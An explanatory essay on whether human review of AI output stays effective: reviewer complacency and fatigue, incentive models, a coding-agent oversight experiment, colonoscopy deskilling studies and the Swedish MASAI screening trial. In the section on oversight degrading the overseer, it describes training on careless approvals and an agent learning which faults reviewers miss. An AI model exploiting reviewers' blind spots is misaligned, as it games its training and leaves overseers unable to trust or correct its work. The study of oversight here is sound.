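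Complacency develops more slowly, as people stop monitoring a system that keeps working. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). One described examining the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Several didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong. Others had stopped on purpose because the task didn't matter much.

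### Too many requests

Approval fatigue depends on how many decisions a person has to make, even in a short session. One interviewee said that a long exchange with an agent could consist mostly of answers such as "yes" and "no". The evidence for approval fatigue in AI work is weaker than for the prevalence effect, and consists largely of interviews and ambiguous approval rates.

Permission prompts resemble Fleck and Mitroff's task in that both involve hundreds of quick decisions where the answer is almost always the same. If the resemblance holds, some bad approvals are slips that reviewers could fix with an undo button, at least for commands that can be undone. Prompting reviewers less often is the more obvious remedy.

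### What it costs to pay people to look

Even fully alert reviewers may decide that checking is not worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, described this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. In a simple version, an employer cannot see whether a reviewer checks, so it pays a bonus *w* whenever the final output is right. Checking takes the reviewer time and effort worth *k*, the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a check catches an error with probability *h*.

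A reviewer who never checks earns *w*(1 − *p*) on average. One who checks earns *w*(1 − *p* + *ph*) − *k*. Checking pays only if the extra *wph* covers the cost:

**w ≥ k / (ph)**

In the table, *k* = $1 and *h* = 0.8. The last column gives the smallest loss from an escaped error that makes paying the bonus better for the employer than paying nothing and getting no checks.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per correct output | Loss at which the employer gains |
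|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | about $153 |
| 1% | $125 | about $15,600 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | about $1.56 million |

The check is worth its $1 cost whenever an escaped error would cost more than the amount in the middle column. With an error rate of 0.1% and a possible loss of $100,000, the check is worth doing, but the employer does better to skip it because it would pay the reviewer $1,250 on nearly every item, almost always for output that was already right.

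A fine of $1,250 for each wrong output would give the same incentive at far less cost to the employer, because reviewers would rarely have to pay it. But few people would accept that risk for a task worth about a dollar, so the paradox assumes that employers can't impose such fines.

According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of the research, employers may respond by delaying AI, relying on it entirely and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Bastani and Cachon recommend rewarding oversight explicitly and using AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses, so people know which tasks to check.

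Taken literally, the model is too pessimistic, because it predicts that nobody checks without a large bonus. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers got only $15 or course credit and still found about 70% of the rare tools. Conscience, habit and fear of blame also motivate people to check. The model is more convincing in predicting that people check less as errors become rarer, since each check then prevents less harm.

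Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, keeping reviewers attentive requires higher pay as the error rate, *p*, falls. With a fixed bonus per correct output, the necessary pay grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. For more sophisticated schemes, and workers who don't mind risk, they prove only that it grows at least as fast as log(1/*p*). As the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* grows a hundredfold, while log(1/*p*) triples.

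They propose paying reviewers for catching seeded errors. If 5% of items contain one, a bonus of $25 for each one caught makes checking worthwhile in the example above, however good the AI is. The bonus then averages $1 per item, which equals the cost of checking. The scheme fails if reviewers can tell seeded errors from natural ones.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*. In their model, AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only a little easier, so the gap in effort between the two grows. Firms then have to pay more for careful work, and some redesign the job so that it no longer requires care.

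*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses both how much to delegate and how hard to check. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share delegated, so the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing. Two workers with nearly equal checking ability can therefore behave completely differently, even if neither is biased. People who check well become more valuable to their employer when they get AI, while some who check poorly become less valuable because they delegate work they should have done themselves.

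In this model, the benefit of checking is also proportional to the AI's failure rate. If that rate falls from 35%, the value in the researchers' worked example, to 5%, the first bit of checking has to be seven times as productive for a rational worker to check at all. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers act on what they believe the AI can do, so misjudging it can waste the benefit of a better AI.

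### When people do check and still miss the error

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment that separates effort from results. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants that those checks covered only basic functions.

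In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The researchers measured how carefully participants thought they had checked (perceived oversight), what they did to check (behavioural oversight) and whether they found and fixed the defect (effective oversight). Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

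| Silent-defect tasks in which participants… | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| did some checking of their own | 33 | 32 |
| checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Nearly every participant checked something. Of the 43 defects that survived, 28 were missed because the participant's checks were too general or looked for the wrong problem, and six because the participant relied on the automatic checks alone. In five other cases the participant misread the available evidence, and in four the participant saw the defect but did not manage to fix it.

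Participants' confidence ratings were almost no help in identifying missed defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.3 for defects they fixed and 4.1 for those they missed, and it barely changed after they saw their results. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, at least when the researchers compared the same person's ratings across tasks. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught.

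People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. On the successful tasks, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate good oversight, which weakens the case for monitoring reviewers with sensors.

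The rarity of errors can't explain these misses, because the agent's first attempt was wrong in two out of three tasks. People did better in the second round, after they had seen their results, although hardly any more of them checked. They aimed their checks better and understood the results better.

A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the evidence is weak. The overall catch rate is also a poor basis for generalising, because it ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and at least one participant made less effort because the stakes felt low.

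### Aiming attention

One reply is that people can review well if checks are few, matter a great deal, and come where the AI is known to be weak. Suppose 10,000 outputs contain 100 errors, and tired reviewers who read everything catch 60% of them and miss 40. If a filter instead selects 1,000 risky outputs containing 80 of the errors, and reviewers catch 80% of those, they find 64. That leaves 36 errors undetected, with a tenth of the reading. Errors also make up 8% of the selected outputs, up from 1%, so the bonus in the simple version of Bastani and Cachon's model drops from $125 to about $16.

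But if the filter finds only 50 of the errors, 60 escape. The reply therefore depends on whether anyone can predict where the AI will fail. Wharton's summary describes modern AI as failing "rarely, but unpredictably", and the LeadDev survey suggests that reviewers often can't tell which changes are risky.

Experiments partly support the reply. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a rare letter T and added 50 extra trials with feedback. Every extra trial contained a T for 50 of the students, and half of them did for the other 52. The students then found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. When people had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking showed that the extra trials drew people's gaze towards shapes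 like the target but didn't make them inspect more items. This kind of practice helps reviewers find the types of error that someone thought to include in it.

Other attempts have been less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also produced more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people check each case.

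Targeted rewards also help, within limits. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards made people better at detecting rare targets, but that rarity had a larger effect than reward. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement adds most improved the joint performance of people and AI. The bonuses also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks.

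Even when reviewers check the right place, they must be able to think of what might be wrong there. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is unsurprising. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

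## Do people who check less lose the ability to check?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic version of this worry in *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate a job because a machine does it better than people, then keep a person on hand for the cases the machine can't manage. Those tend to be the hard cases, so the person needs more skill than before. But the machine has taken over the routine work through which people used to build and keep that skill, and they get less practice as the machine improves.

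Deskilling means losing unaided ability at a task after a machine takes over part of it. It differs from a lapse of attention, which can end as soon as the reviewer decides to look properly. If deskilling is common among people who review AI work, a team that cuts human review may be unable to restore it when needed. Bainbridge's argument is plausible, but there are few direct measurements of AI's effect on experienced people. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for clinicians whose skills had declined after exposure to AI and found direct evidence in only one study.

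### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

That study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

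Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after centres introduced the AI. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

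| | Examinations | Adenoma or cancer found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a drop unlikely to be due to chance alone. It fell at all four centres. After adjustment for the patient's age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were 31% lower than before. Doctors using AI also found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance.

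The fall was uneven. The five women doctors' detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but account for roughly two thirds of the overall fall. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high rates tend to be followed by more typical ones.

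It is also unclear whether the doctors missed anything serious. They found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and found cancer in 8 of the 648 later patients, compared with 6 of the 795 earlier ones. These numbers are too small to rule out a change in either direction.

### What else could explain the fall

The patients differed between the two periods. The later group had more men (45% instead of 38%), which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, which should have lowered the rate. Statistical adjustment can account for age and sex fairly well, but adjusting for the reason for the examination is harder because it was unknown for 37% of patients. According to *The Institutional Window*, the article now has a corrigendum restoring this variable to the analysis.

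The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. These examinations filled time previously spent on screening, so the doctors were not necessarily busier overall. But patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

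The detection rate could be low both with and without the AI because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had become less capable and the AI made up for only part of their loss. The study can't be used to tell which, because it had no comparison group of doctors at similar clinics who never got the AI and whose results covered the same months.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they pull the camera out. This is a serious gap, because shorter inspections would suggest that doctors were making less effort, while equally long ones would suggest that they had become less skilled. Zhou also thinks it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were allocated by date.

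Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefit if the doctors in the unaided group have already become used to it. Most of these trials compare examinations with and without AI during the same period. In the Polish data, such a comparison favours the AI by 2.9 points (25.3% to 22.4%), although doctors had scored higher than either figure before AI was introduced. Zhou replies that the conclusion about trials is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the unaided group had used AI before.

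The journal printed several letters about the study, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### Norway and Japan found no lasting loss

The closest thing to such a trial so far is a Norwegian study that Mori also worked on, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). In it, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

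| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI. After it was taken away, they were about as good as at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Their odds of finding a polyp after losing the AI were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate (0.69), but not a modest one.

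The trial had no control group either, and it has weaknesses that could hide a loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the less experienced group, that phase came an average of about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have cancelled out some deskilling. The AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been averse to using it, which would make them unlikely to lose skill because of it.

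The two studies also measured unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided examinations, while those with low rates showed no significant change. The long period is a strength, but doctors also learn a lot in three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

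*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, points out a more worrying pattern. Doctors found more adenomas overall with the AI, but without it they found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths, which would be distraction rather than deskilling. The study also did not assign patients at random. Still, an overall detection rate can stay steady while people get worse at finding what matters most, and the same could happen to code reviewers whose AI tools flag many small faults.

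### Lost, never acquired or withheld

A person's unaided work can get worse after AI arrives for three reasons. The person may have lost a skill, in which case they do badly even when trying hard and need practice to recover. They may never have acquired the skill and need to be taught it. Or they may still have it but be making less effort, in which case they can recover at once if given a reason to.

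The Polish results look more like withheld effort than lost skill, if AI caused them at all. The doctors' unaided examinations fell from 795 to 648 between the periods the study counted, so they kept about four fifths of their unaided practice. People with decades of experience would probably not forget how to find adenomas within three months while still practicing that much. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support, and another in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. Withheld effort would also fit the Norwegian result, since people who know that the AI is gone for good have good reason to look carefully again.

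The most common remedy is regular periods of work with the AI switched off, which Van de Sande and colleagues recommend to maintain unaided skills. But the Polish doctors already did nearly half of their examinations with the AI off, and detection fell in those examinations. Unaided practice may therefore do little for people who aren't trying, unless someone also shows them what they missed.

Pilots are the usual example of people losing a skill. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. This supports Bainbridge's general point, but it is only a rough guide to code review, because flying by hand depends on trained movements as well as judgement, and people may lose the two at different speeds.

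There is better evidence that relying on AI keeps people from learning skills than that it makes them lose skills they have. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin studied programmers who were learning an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), those who relied on AI gained little speed on average and ended up worse at reading and debugging code unaided. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence about causes than the Polish before-and-after comparison. But the trial studied people learning something new, so it doesn't show whether experienced programmers forget what they already know.

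Singh and colleagues describe a similar result in schools. Students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but once the tutor was gone they scored below classmates who had never had it.

AI doesn't always get in the way of learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with Norway's less experienced doctors showing no loss. One possible reason is that the trainee still does most of the work, steering the camera and inspecting the bowel, while the AI points out examples of what to look for. A coding agent can do the entire task, leaving a learner to practise only approving the result.

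### The reliability paradox

Singh and colleagues built Bainbridge's argument into a mathematical model of how much firms involve workers in tasks that AI can do. Their main results concern workers who can change jobs, but the model's assumptions about learning and forgetting also lead to what *The Institutional Window* calls the "reliability paradox". Suppose that a person works actively on a share *h* of cases and leaves the rest to the AI. The AI fails in a fraction *p* of cases. If people learn only from failures, at a rate *f*, the skill they gain is *f* × *p* × *h*. They forget at a rate *g* in the cases they leave to the AI, so the skill they lose is *g* × (1 − *h*). Skill holds steady when the two are equal:

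**fph = g(1 − h)**

**h = g / (fp + g)**

As the AI improves, people must work on a larger share of cases to keep the skill needed to replace it. With *g* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.5, they must work on 33% of cases when the AI fails 20% of the time and 83% when it fails 2% of the time.

*The Institutional Window* applies the formula to several occupations and concludes that radiologists would have to read about 92% of cases themselves, and that programmers would have to work on about 75%. These figures are illustrative. The forgetting rate for radiologists is based partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, and the one for programmers on a fall in the employment of young workers, which does not measure skill.

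The paradox depends on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases in which the AI was right. *The Institutional Window* also gives a version without it. If working through a correct case teaches a fraction *k* as much as working through a failure, the share becomes:

**h = g / (f(k + p(1 − k)) + g)**

| What a correct case teaches, compared with a failure | AI fails in 20% of cases | 2% | 0.2% |
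|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| A tenth as much | 26% | 46% | 50% |
| Half as much | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Just as much | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The required share still rises as the AI improves, except in the last row, but it no longer approaches 100%. Even if people learn only a tenth as much from a correct case as from a failure, they never need to work on more than half of cases. How much the paradox matters in practice therefore depends on *k*, which nobody has measured.

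*The Institutional Window* argues that *k* is close to zero, citing an experiment in which inexperienced readers of medical images did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This is weak support because the experiment tested whether bad advice misleads people on the spot, and it provides little evidence about what they learn from checking good advice over several months. How much they learn probably depends heavily on how they check. A reviewer can learn something from a correct case by working out the expected answer before looking at the AI's, but probably not by glancing at the AI's answer and pressing "approve".

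The formula is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that people notice every failure in the cases they work on. If reviewers catch and learn from only a fifth of failures, they learn as much from an AI with a 2% failure rate as they would from one with a 0.4% rate if they caught every failure, and the required share rises from 83% to 96%. Poor reviewers would then get worse partly because they don't find out what they missed.

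Teams can also have people practise on old cases that include failures. If a fifth of those cases contain errors, the formula gives 33% again, however reliable the current AI is. Pilots use simulators in more or less the same way.

Singh and colleagues' model has two limits that matter for reviewers. It assumes that people who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill whatever they do, so it applies only to people the AI already outperforms. It also assumes that everyone can see a failure, after which the person takes over, whereas reviewers have the harder task of noticing that something has failed.

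The formula also doesn't settle whether the skill is worth keeping. In the version with a single employer, the firm trains workers only enough to be a useful fallback, so it trains them less as future failures become rarer. This can be sensible when every failure does about the same harm. But the model values every task equally, so it is a poor guide when a rare failure could wipe out a customer's data. Firms may also train workers too little because workers can take their skills to another employer. In the model, letting workers change jobs reduces training if workers don't care much about how well a job builds their skills. If they do care, firms may use training to attract them.

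### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the most forceful case that supervising AI weakens people's ability to do so, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents do more of the work, people have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build up knowledge of a problem. They also lose track of what the agent is doing, so they are poorly prepared to step in. New users may never learn enough to judge the work.

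They also describe a feedback loop that goes beyond Bainbridge. Developers often use people's approvals and ratings to train or evaluate AI systems. A tired reviewer tends to approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training will favour more output of this kind, which makes careless review even easier. An agent could also learn which faults its reviewers tend to miss. All of this can happen without anyone intending it, because the training rewards approval instead of correct work.

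The first half of the argument gives reason for concern, but the evidence doesn't establish that anyone has lost the ability to check. Much of it consists of people's own reports of losing focus, or of studies in which they relied too much on AI while using it, which are problems of attention and trust. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings of people writing essays with AI, but that task is very different from reviewing an agent's actions. They present the feedback loop as a possibility, and no experiment has yet traced it from tired reviewers through training to worse review.

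The slogan also conflates using AI with overseeing it. Approving an agent's work without thinking (a *k* of zero in the formula above) may well erode skill, but checking it carefully (a higher *k*) is a form of practice.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that people using a search engine have a page to evaluate, whereas people using an agent have to authorise a series of actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Another objection is that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but say people rarely study explanations closely and may trust the AI more just because it gives one.

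The last objection is that well-aligned AI won't need supervision. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such AI yet, and that training on human preferences can't produce it if the raters no longer judge well. This is a good reason to check approvals against an independent measure of quality before training on them, but it doesn't rule out that AI will eventually need much less supervision.

Specific remedies fit the different causes of decline better than a general call for vigilance would. Regular work without AI addresses lost skill. Having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's keeps them thinking during ordinary work. Breaks and rotation help with fatigue, and removing output targets gives reviewers less reason to hold back effort.

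### Which skills can safely lapse

Losing a skill doesn't always reduce safety. Van de Sande and colleagues describe the Polish result as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest, much as they did with calculators. A doctor whose AI spots growths might spend more time making sure the camera covers the whole bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading.

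The general point is sound, but the Polish study doesn't support it. Reallocation means getting better at something else, and Budzyń and colleagues found no such gain. The doctors may have improved in ways nobody measured, but until someone finds an improvement, the lower detection rate isn't evidence of reallocation.

People can safely lose a skill if something else reliably catches the resulting errors, or if there will be time to relearn it or find someone who still has it. Programmers can safely forget how to spell a command, because the program won't run if they get it wrong and they can look it up. But they still need to be able to notice that a billing program ignores refunds, because that program will run despite the mistake.

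Reviewers therefore need to be able to work out the right result without relying on the agent's account, think of a test that could prove the agent wrong, and read code well enough to trace a fault to its cause. They also need to recognise when they don't know enough to judge the work, unlike the developer who approved every line of a feature in a language that was new to them. When an agent is already doing damage, someone has to know how to stop it and restore what it changed, because there will be no time to learn.

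Reading and debugging are on this list, unlike typing speed and memory for routine code, and both suffered in Shen and Tamkin's trial. It is unclear whether people can keep these abilities without regularly writing code themselves. Experienced programmers may manage for years on what they already know, but newcomers don't have that knowledge yet, so cutting back their unaided work is riskier. Some employers already treat newcomers differently. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI, according to Singh and colleagues.

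## Has less human checking been shown to do as well?

Researchers have directly compared more and less human checking in at least two settings, and less checking did about as well or better in both. In Swedish breast cancer screening, software picks out the scans that need a second radiologist. In Claude Code, an automated check now handles most of the approvals that users once gave by hand. The two results support different conclusions because the radiologists were good at the checking they gave up, while Claude Code's users were mostly bad at it.

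### One radiologist instead of two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether one radiologist would be enough for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to the usual double reading or to reading with AI support.

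In the study that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, software called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read the about 7% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score throughout, but were told to study the scan before switching on the software's marks around suspicious spots. For roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

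*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which add the cancers found after screening (the last three rows).

| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
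| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. Radiologists did 44% less reading, caught a larger share of the cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms.

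The software's marks probably explain part of the gain, but the risk score may have helped too. Because people miss more targets when they expect few, Hernström and colleagues told radiologists which scans were likely to contain cancer. They hoped this would reduce misses among the risky scans and false alarms among the rest. Radiologists did 181 readings for each cancer found, compared with 419 under double reading. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans the software had put in the riskiest group, so they weren't simply obeying it.

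### Counting the cancers that surface later

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This was the main measure because the number of cancers found at screening can't show whether the lighter procedure is safe. That number depends on the radiologists' own decisions, and it rises if they find growths that would never have caused harm.

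Interval cancers are escaped errors that come to light without any help from the reviewers. A woman might find a lump, a laboratory confirms the cancer, and a registry records it. This makes up for a weakness in the trial, whose sixteen radiologists, two of them investigators, knew which group each scan belonged to. Interval cancers also tend to be aggressive. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, the trial's senior author, Kristina Lång, calls their rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality".

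MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. In this kind of trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method could be and still be acceptable, then check whether the data rule out anything worse than that. An ordinary trial tests whether the new method is better. If it finds no clear difference, that doesn't prove the old and new methods are equally good, because a small trial can miss even a large difference.

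The MASAI researchers set this margin at 20% and calculated that they needed 100,000 women. The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is below 1.20, so the method narrowly passed.

The range also includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez describes the result as a 12% reduction. That is the best single estimate, but it comes from a difference between 82 and 93 cancers, which chance could easily produce.

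A 20% increase over the rate seen under double reading would mean about 350 more interval cancers for every million women screened, and whether that is acceptable is a value judgement.

Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of misses, because some grow so fast that nobody could have seen them at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Only 31% of those scans showed visible signs of cancer.

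Random assignment should spread the fast-growing cancers evenly between the groups, so they don't bias the comparison, but they do make it less sensitive. If 31% of the 93 interval cancers under double reading were visible misses, there were about 29 visible misses. An 18% rise in all interval cancers, the worst case within the confidence interval, would mean about 17 more. If all 17 were visible misses, visible misses would have risen by nearly 60%. Interval cancers alone therefore rule out only a large increase in misses, but the 76 additional cancers found at screening make any increase unlikely.

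Counting both screening and interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of actual cancers. Some of the 65 extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner is a benefit. Others might never have caused harm, in which case detecting them inflated the sensitivity figure and led to needless treatment.

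Some of the results are reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into nearby tissue, and the number of the mildest early growths did not rise. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48), which gives no sign that the software helped with easy cases at the expense of dangerous ones. Lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, may be an exception. Radiologists with AI support found 31 invasive lobular cancers at screening, and those without it found 40. Chance could explain this difference, but it would be worth checking in a larger trial.

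### What the Swedish result leaves open

In MASAI, the average number of radiologist readings per woman fell from about 2.1 to 1.2. At least one radiologist still read every woman's scan, so the trial did not test going from one human check to none.

A 44% cut in readings also saves less of radiologists' time than that figure suggests. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated that reading screening scans takes up 9% of radiologists' working time at Norwegian breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore save 4.5% of their working time. If the software also led radiologists to recall 5.5% of women instead of 3.2%, the extra appointments would take more time than the AI saved. In MASAI, recalls rose by about 8%, which could be due to chance.

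It also matters which human check is removed. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, found that using AI to choose which scans get two readers reliably cuts work by about half without reducing detection. Using AI as the second reader for every scan may just move the work to arbitration, where radiologists settle disagreements. In a study of 50,000 British women, summarised by the French cancer site cancer.fr, arbitrators rejected many of the AI's false alarms but also some correct warnings of cancers that surfaced later.

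It is unclear how well the result would hold elsewhere. MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were very experienced. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* estimates how well such software ranks scans with cancer above those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score is 0.89, but in a new setting it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. If a programme copied the Swedish procedure with weaker software, more scans with cancer would be read by only one radiologist.

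In Britain, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled a similar procedure and found the same 44% saving, with one cancer missed compared with double reading. A new English trial may provide stronger evidence. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

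MASAI also can't show how years of AI support would affect the radiologists. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so they kept doing about half their sessions without AI. Radiologists in a programme that used AI for every scan would no longer get that unaided practice. The fall in unaided detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres is a reason to keep measuring how well radiologists detect cancer without AI.

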